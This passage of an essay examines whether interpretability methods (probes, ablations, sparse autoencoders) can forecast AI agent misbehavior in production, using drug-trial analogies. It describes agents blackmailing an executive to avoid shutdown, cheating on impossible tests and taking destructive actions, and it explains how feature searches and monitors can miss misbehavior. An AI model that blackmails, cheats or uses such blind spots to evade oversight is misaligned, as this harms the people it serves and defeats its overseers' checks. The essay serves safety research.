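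They scored each method by how reliably it ranked correct answers above wrong ones (AUC-ROC, where guessing gives 0.5). Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar input, and its average score was 13.84% above that of earlier methods. The price questions show why this matters for anyone who hopes to take a probe from the lab to production:

| Method | Familiar price questions | Prices in another currency |
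|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe on the last token of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The ordinary probe was more accurate on familiar questions, but it was not much better than guessing when the currency sign changed. Accuracy in the lab was a poor predictor of which method would keep working.

Counterfactual simulation also needs no examples of wrong answers. A method that learns only from good behavior would suit researchers who want to forecast a misbehavior that has never happened, because they have no examples of it from production.

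But Huang and colleagues predicted correctness, which is not the same as good behavior. An agent that blackmails an executive may have understood every email correctly, including who has the power to cancel the shutdown. To use the method here, researchers would need an account of the mechanism by which a model declines to blackmail people, and nobody has one as clear as the algorithm for the price question. On the multiple-choice exam, Huang and colleagues had only a crude account of the mechanism, and for familiar questions the methods based on causes did no better than the model's own confidence.

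The method is closer to useful in the coding agent's case. Suppose researchers found a variable for "the tests contradict the specification" and showed that it causes the agent to report the contradiction. They could then check whether the agent computes this variable in a customer's project. If it does not, the agent probably won't report the contradiction, but it might cheat, ask for help or fail honestly.

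The predictions also require having the unfamiliar input. Huang and colleagues ran the network on each new question and examined its internals. This helps when someone has the input and cannot tell whether the answer is right, but it cannot forecast the response to an email that nobody has written. Their new inputs also differed fairly modestly from the familiar ones, changing the wording, language or spelling but not the task.

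Activity that causes a behavior can still be a poor predictor of it. Some activity early in the network strongly affected the answers but hardly helped to predict which ones were right, probably because the network computed this activity easily whether or not it went on to make a mistake. The "desperate" pattern could also be a poor predictor if it rose in every session with a shutdown threat, including the many in which the agent then behaved well.

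### Forecasting from a pattern that is not the cause

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) predicted how networks would behave on unfamiliar inputs without examining their internals on those inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, which have the same basic design as most language models, to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. A network could learn either of two rules. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the number of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*.

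- **Counting:** The string is valid if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- **Nesting:** The string is valid if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and also *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) at every position *j*, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened.

The two rules agreed on every string in the training data, and all 270 networks learned to sort such strings with at least 99% accuracy. The rules disagree on a string like "())(()", which has three parentheses of each kind but closes one too many at the third symbol. The researchers wanted to predict which rule each network would apply to strings like this, using only its internal activity on familiar strings.

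The networks' attention heads determine how much a network draws on each earlier symbol. Some heads consistently separated the symbols where *c*(*j*) exceeds *o*(*j*) from the rest. Such a head seems to track nesting, which suggests that a network with one will follow the nesting rule, and the networks that had one usually did.

The researchers then removed the pattern by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. As expected, this made networks with one of the two main types of nesting head worse at applying the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, but it made networks with the other, much more common type better at it. Heads of the more common type were a sign that a network would follow the rule, even though they interfered with it. Similarly, antibodies are a good sign that someone has had an infection, even though they fight it.

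They repeated the study with 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Again, a pattern of attention on familiar sentences predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar ones, but this time removing the pattern barely changed the model's behavior.

These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causes make the best predictors, because the two teams were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers from a single network would be wrong, and it helps to know whether the network is using its normal mechanism on a given input. Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks had learned a rule, and a side effect of learning the rule predicts that as well as a cause does.

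A developer could therefore use the "desperate" pattern to forecast misbehavior even if it isn't a cause. Anthropic has suggested tracking such patterns during deployment as an early warning, which only requires that they predict misbehavior reliably. Reliable prediction wouldn't be enough to justify ablating the pattern to prevent the misbehavior, because ablation would make things worse if the pattern resembled the more common type of nesting head.

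Li and colleagues' ablations also cast doubt on the link that Steel's method takes from the lab. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). The researchers suggest that the networks had backup circuits that worked on familiar strings but not on others. If language models have such circuits too, researchers may learn little from an ablation in the lab about what the same ablation would do in production.

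One group of networks is an even clearer warning for developers whose models behave well in the lab. On unfamiliar strings, these networks followed neither rule and classified a string as valid whenever its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They cannot have used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones, so testing on those strings would never have revealed it. The researchers think the shortcut was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on.

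Blackmail would be hard to forecast the way Li and colleagues forecast the nesting rule. To show that nesting heads were a good predictor of the rule, they had to observe the behavior of many networks on the unfamiliar strings. Doing the same for blackmail would require many models whose behavior in production is already known, including some that had blackmailed people. This is a weaker form of the extrapolator's circle, because a predictor that held up on past models could be used on a new one before its release. Developers may already have enough past models to try this for cheating on tests. They would also have to find a suitable predictor, which Li and colleagues expect to be harder in large models, where a single attention head matters less.

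### A competition to predict robustness

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a current competition that sets a similar problem with much stronger models. Contestants are given a hard mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still get the right answer when the organizers change the problem, for example by giving a triangle different side lengths. The models come from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems, and the test consists of about 240 problem-model pairs.

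The organizers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A method based on how confident the model was while reasoning was right 69% of the time.

The organizers planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026, and the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop on 11 December. No results seem to have appeared by 5 December. The rules let contestants use anything they can measure, including the model's outputs, so a high winning score would not necessarily be a success for interpretability. Like Huang and colleagues' work, the competition is about correct answers, so even a method that won by reading circuits would need testing on misbehavior.

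### When the change alters the mechanism

All these methods assume that the mechanism stays the same while someone makes a forecast about it. Steel was concerned about *structure-altering interventions*, which change the causal relationships the forecast relies on, so that acting on a true generalization can make it false.

Trott quotes Steel's main example, which comes from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone was better off, including poor villagers who lived on field wages. But the first crop now had to be harvested quickly so that the second could be planted, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire people. The laborers' wages fell. Landowners also no longer needed to secure workers for future harvests, so the customs that had helped them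 do this declined, including village-wide feasts, harvest bonuses and lower rents in bad years. Someone who had carefully studied how harvests affected wages before the project would have expected a second harvest to bring more paid work.

Connecting an agent to company email could change the office in a similar way, and old email archives would not show the changes. Staff who know that the agent reads everything might discuss private matters elsewhere, which would remove one of the two conditions that trigger blackmail. Managers might also discover that agents work faster under threat of shutdown, which would make the second condition, a shutdown threat, routine.

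Retraining changes the agent itself. Suppose a developer learns from a lab study that impossible tests raise the "desperate" pattern, and trains the agent until they no longer do. If the training still rewards the agent for passing tests, the agent may learn to cheat in a way that doesn't involve the pattern. The study would have been right about the old agent, but the retraining it prompted would have produced an agent to which it no longer applies. Anthropic raises a related concern that training a model not to *express* emotion might leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to hide them.

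Ordinary training has such effects too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acquired its emotion patterns when it first learned to predict text, but its later training as an assistant made "broody" and "gloomy" more active and "exasperated" less active. A direction can therefore persist through retraining but activate in different situations. Researchers who have both versions of a model can check for this by repeating the first half-test on the new version.

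Nobody can run such a check on systems that do not exist yet. Forecasts about future systems assume that those systems will have the kinds of parts researchers now study, and that those parts will still determine what the systems do.

The first assumption could fail if developers adopt a new design. Li and colleagues could read attention heads because all their networks had them. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has no explicit attention. In 2024, researchers showed that Mamba's computation is equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they had to adapt their tools to use this. So far such adaptations have been possible, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and they may produce designs that people find much harder to read.

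The second assumption can fail even if the network never changes. An agent that keeps notes in a file can write down a plan on Monday, then read it and carry it out on Thursday. A pattern that was active while it wrote the plan may be inactive while it acts. A plan can also be spread across several agents, none of which has any unusual activity. A half-test on the network alone would miss both cases. The developer can include an existing agent's notes, its tools and the other agents in the test, but she can only assume that next year's agent will work like this year's until she learns otherwise, which is simple induction.

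## What follows when the feature is not found

A developer who has traced cheating to the "desperate" pattern in the lab might search production transcripts for the pattern and find nothing. This tells her much less than finding it would have. If the agent cheats in one replayed transcript and stops when she ablates the pattern, she knows that the mechanism can work in production. But to conclude that agents in production *won't* cheat, she needs an argument that covers every transcript, including those she has never seen:

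1. Agents in production cheat only through the "desperate" pattern. (There is no other route.)
2. If the pattern were at work in a sampled transcript, her tool would detect it.
3. The sample includes the conditions that trigger the pattern.
4. Her tool finds the pattern nowhere in the sample.
5. Therefore, agents in production will not cheat.

Interpretability is most useful for testing the premise about detection, because researchers can put the pattern into a transcript and check whether the tool finds it. It is less useful for testing the premise that there is no other route to cheating, because ablation shows whether cheating survives without the pattern only on the tasks researchers run. It helps very little with the premise about triggers, which depends on what customers do and which sessions the developer collects.

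Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that the agent would cheat in production. If it would, there is an 80% chance that it does so through the pattern, a 90% chance that her tool detects the pattern, and a 50% chance that her sample includes a trigger. If these are independent, the search would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. When it finds nothing, the probability that the agent would cheat becomes

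(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.39

So an empty search lowers her estimate from 50% to 39%. Finding the pattern and confirming its effect in a replay would have raised it to nearly 100%. If all three chances were 95%, an empty search would lower her estimate to about 12%.

### A route that the monkeys lacked

TGN1412, the antibody that monkeys had tolerated, probably harmed people through a type of T cell that responds to it only in humans. If so, these monkeys could not have revealed the danger, however carefully the researchers watched them.

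In March 2006, six healthy men received the drug in London and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, describe what happened next. All six men who received the drug had an inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes, and within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived. (*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* gives one death, apparently by mistake.)

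Drugs often cause harm by unexpected routes. Most adverse effects come from a drug acting on something other than its intended target, according to *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018). One well-known route is a potassium channel in the heart. Drugs that block it can disturb the heart's rhythm, so developers routinely test for this, for example on heart fibers from sheep. They abandon a drug that tests positive, but one that tests negative must still pass through the rest of its safety testing.

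A search for the "desperate" pattern is like the heart test. Finding the pattern at work is a good reason to act, but failing to find it rules out at most one route to cheating. The production agent may also have a route that the lab agent lacks. For example, if only the production agent keeps notes between sessions, no lab run will reveal cheating that depends on those notes.

### The drugs that stopped the extra beats

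After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors expected drugs that suppress these beats to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

Journal Watch's summary of the final results reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped both drugs early, and later stopped moricizine because of excess deaths too.

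According to Veeva's copy of the trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and randomized only those who responded. They had therefore checked an intermediate step of the mechanism in the same patients they wanted to help. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more people died. The extra beats were not a bottleneck, because the drugs also affected survival by a route that bypassed them.

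A developer who trains an agent to have a weaker "desperate" pattern could make the same mistake. She could confirm that the pattern is weaker in every production session and conclude that the agent is safer, even though the training also made it more reckless. Steering Claude toward calmer emotions increased destructive actions in real coding sessions. The CAST researchers discovered the harm because they counted deaths as well as irregular heartbeats, and the developer would likewise have to count how often the agent misbehaves.

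### Four problems with relying on mechanisms

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) use CAST as a central example in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. They identify four problems, all of which have counterparts in neural networks.

| Problem | Medical example | Neural-network counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete or mistaken | The CAST drugs activated an unsuspected mechanism that increased deaths | The agent cheats through a feature that nobody has identified |
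| A mechanism found in the lab may work differently outside it | St. John's wort activates enzymes that break down many steroids, but a clinical study suggested that it didn't lower levels of androgenic steroids | A circuit explains cheating on lab tasks but not on customers' projects |
| Mechanisms can behave paradoxically | Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures | Strengthening a feature for risky code sometimes makes the model refuse |
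| Comparing mechanisms leads back into the extrapolator's circle | Studies of how humans process aflatoxin seem to make the rat studies redundant | Replays of production transcripts seem to make the lab study redundant |

The argument about the circle is the least convincing of the four. Howick and colleagues object that one of the human studies Steel cites used only blood samples in the laboratory and didn't measure clinical outcomes. But this also explains why the rats were still needed. A blood sample can show how people process aflatoxin without showing that it gives them cancer.

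The other three problems are serious, especially for someone arguing from a feature's absence. If knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, nobody can be confident of having listed every route to a behavior. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* replies that Howick and colleagues are too pessimistic about extrapolation in general. Predicting an outcome from a mechanism alone is hard, but someone extrapolating from an animal study already knows that the drug has an effect in the animal. The chapter also argues that the worry applies more to outcomes for a whole organism than to effects on single components. By this reasoning, "impossible tests raise the 'desperate' pattern in production" is a safer extrapolation than "the agent will not cheat in production".

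Howick and colleagues also think knowledge of mechanisms sometimes helps. Aspirin benefits people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a CT scan can distinguish the two. Similarly, a developer could sort known cases of cheating by whether the "desperate" pattern contributed to them, and expect weakening the pattern to help only in the cases where it contributed.

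Their other example is benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors should have suspected that the drug might harm them. Knowledge of the mechanism would have been a reason *not* to extrapolate from the trials. Howick and colleagues, like Pérez-González and Iranzo, think such knowledge often helps in this way.

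### A lower standard for suspected harm

How much evidence a developer needs also depends on what she wants to conclude. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* suggests that weaker evidence is enough to extrapolate from experiments on how statins affect yeast cells, because the experiments concern possible side effects, not benefits. Wilde and Parkkinen give a separate reason why warnings are easier to justify. The claim that a chemical is a cancer hazard requires less similarity between animals and people than a claim about how much it raises the risk.

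Regulators apply something like this standard. Aronson and colleagues describe a British committee's review of a hepatitis C treatment containing velpatasvir, which had caused serious birth defects in mice, rats and rabbits. The committee raised a safety concern because defects in all three species suggested that humans might be affected too.

Finding the "desperate" pattern at work in a few replays could therefore justify monitoring the agent more closely, even if the researchers can't say how often it cheats. Removing a safeguard because the pattern wasn't found would require much stronger evidence. Developers who accept the lower standard for precautions will restrict some agents that would have behaved well, so that standard makes most sense where a precaution is easy to take and a mistake would do serious harm.

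### When other components compensate

Compactin looked useless in rats because their livers responded by making more of the enzyme it blocks. An ablation can look ineffective for a similar reason. When researchers remove one component of a language model, others often change in ways that preserve much of the behavior, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. So if ablating the "desperate" pattern in a production replay doesn't reduce cheating, the pattern may still have been contributing to it.

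Researchers disagree about what happens in these cases. Rushing and Nanda found the compensation noisy and thought a single explanation was unlikely. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that there is one: the compensating components were already counteracting the ablated component, and they stop when it is removed, rather than switching on in response.

They tested this on four open models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the strength λ of the core's signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the signal with the one for the opposite answer. If later components switched on only after the signal disappeared, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped.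 Instead, most followed a straight line:

*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Here *E* is a component's contribution to the correct answer, *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed number. Of 81 components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative γ counterweights. The other 16 reinforced the core. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two strengths in between fairly well (*R*² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

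Suppose the "desperate" pattern pushes the agent toward cheating with a strength of 10, and a counterweight pushes back with a strength of 6. Ablating the pattern removes both, so the net push falls by only 4. That figure correctly predicts the effect of ablation in this session but greatly understates how hard the pattern was pushing. If something about another session kept the counterweight from working, the full push of 10 would act on the agent. If the counterweight were also 10, ablation would have no effect, and a search could come up empty even though the pattern was pushing toward cheating.

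Ahmad and colleagues also found that γ tends to be larger where the weights connect a component more closely to the core. Researchers could use this to look for likely counterweights before an ablation and hold them fixed during it. But the study covered true-or-false judgments, and it's unclear whether the same pattern holds for an agent deciding whether to cheat.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports what happened when ten retrieval heads, attention heads that fetch information from earlier in the text, were removed one at a time from the small model Pythia-410M. Some heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so, and backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the same backup response. A null result from one kind of ablation may therefore not hold for another.

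Components also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. A feature that is active at one layer may be much weaker at the next, so a tool that reads a single layer can miss it. The number of corrections per token also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. A search that works on short lab transcripts might therefore work less well on long production ones.

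### What a feature dictionary leaves out

If researchers already have the direction for the "desperate" pattern, they can measure it without an autoencoder. They need an autoencoder to look for routes they don't know about, and that search can reveal only routes that involve features in the autoencoder's dictionary, the set of features it has learned.

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how much of the variance in the network's activity it explains, but this can be misleading. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, which the dictionaries reproduced almost perfectly. The paper calls the remaining variance content variance, and the dictionaries failed to explain 33% of it.

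The arithmetic is simple. Let *V* be the total variance, *w* the share of it along the dominant direction, and *R* the variance that the dictionary fails to explain, almost none of which lies along that direction. The usual measure of what is missing is *R*/*V*. The share missing from the content is about

*R* / ((1 − *w*)*V*)

which is 1/(1 − *w*) times as large. For Qwen, this factor was about 890, so *w* must have been about 99.9%. Across the models tested, standard dictionaries with 64 features active at a time missed between 12% and 33% of the content variance.

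Researchers call what a dictionary misses its *dark matter*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that published figures for it aren't interchangeable, because some measure variance while others measure paths through a circuit or the share of prompts that a method fails to explain. None of these figures gives the probability that a dictionary lacks the feature behind a particular misbehavior. Some of the missing variance may have nothing to do with misbehavior, and one important feature may account for little variance.

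Features for rare misbehavior are especially easy to miss. Training an autoencoder reduces its average error, and a feature active in one session in a million hardly affects that average. Larger dictionaries may not completely solve the problem. When Engels and colleagues modelled how the error falls as dictionaries grow, their formula included a constant amount of error that remains at any dictionary size. Its cause is still unclear.

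Even a dictionary that explains nearly all the variance may contain the wrong features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, some of which systematically occurred together. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features. A true feature's closest match typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, while the threshold for recovery was 0.95. The experiment covered ten of 165 planned settings, and features in real networks may be easier or harder to recover. It still shows that good reconstruction is not enough to support the premise about detection.

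Researchers can check whether the part the autoencoder fails to capture matters for a behavior they have already seen. They replay a transcript in which the agent cheats, but replace the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the agent now cheats much less often while still writing sensible code, the autoencoder has probably lost something that the cheating depends on. Researchers can't run this check for misbehavior that has never occurred, because they have no transcript of it to replay.

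### Testing the search itself

A developer can measure how well her tool detects the "desperate" pattern by adding it to a hundred ordinary production sessions, at the strengths she recorded in the lab. If the tool flags 90 of them, finding nothing in a real search is evidence that the pattern is absent, but if it flags only 20, that evidence is very weak. She should also try weaker versions, since the pattern may be fainter in production. This tests the tool only on a pattern she already knows about, and a model that learned to cheat in a different way may be harder to read, as the model organisms trained by distillation were.

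Sample size also limits the conclusion. If a perfect tool finds nothing in *n* randomly chosen transcripts, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 100,000 transcripts, that is 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to 300 cases in 10 million. This bound applies only to the kinds of session she sampled, so it doesn't cover sessions with a tool that customers start using next month.

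Anthropic drew a conclusion from absent features when it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably found the forbidden database answer by accident. Features for cheating became active later in the same session, which strengthens the inference because the tool could evidently detect them there. But the model may have planned the search in a way that the chosen features didn't capture, so "probably an accident" is about as much as the evidence supports. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra is reliable. That caution is about behavior, but it applies equally to features.
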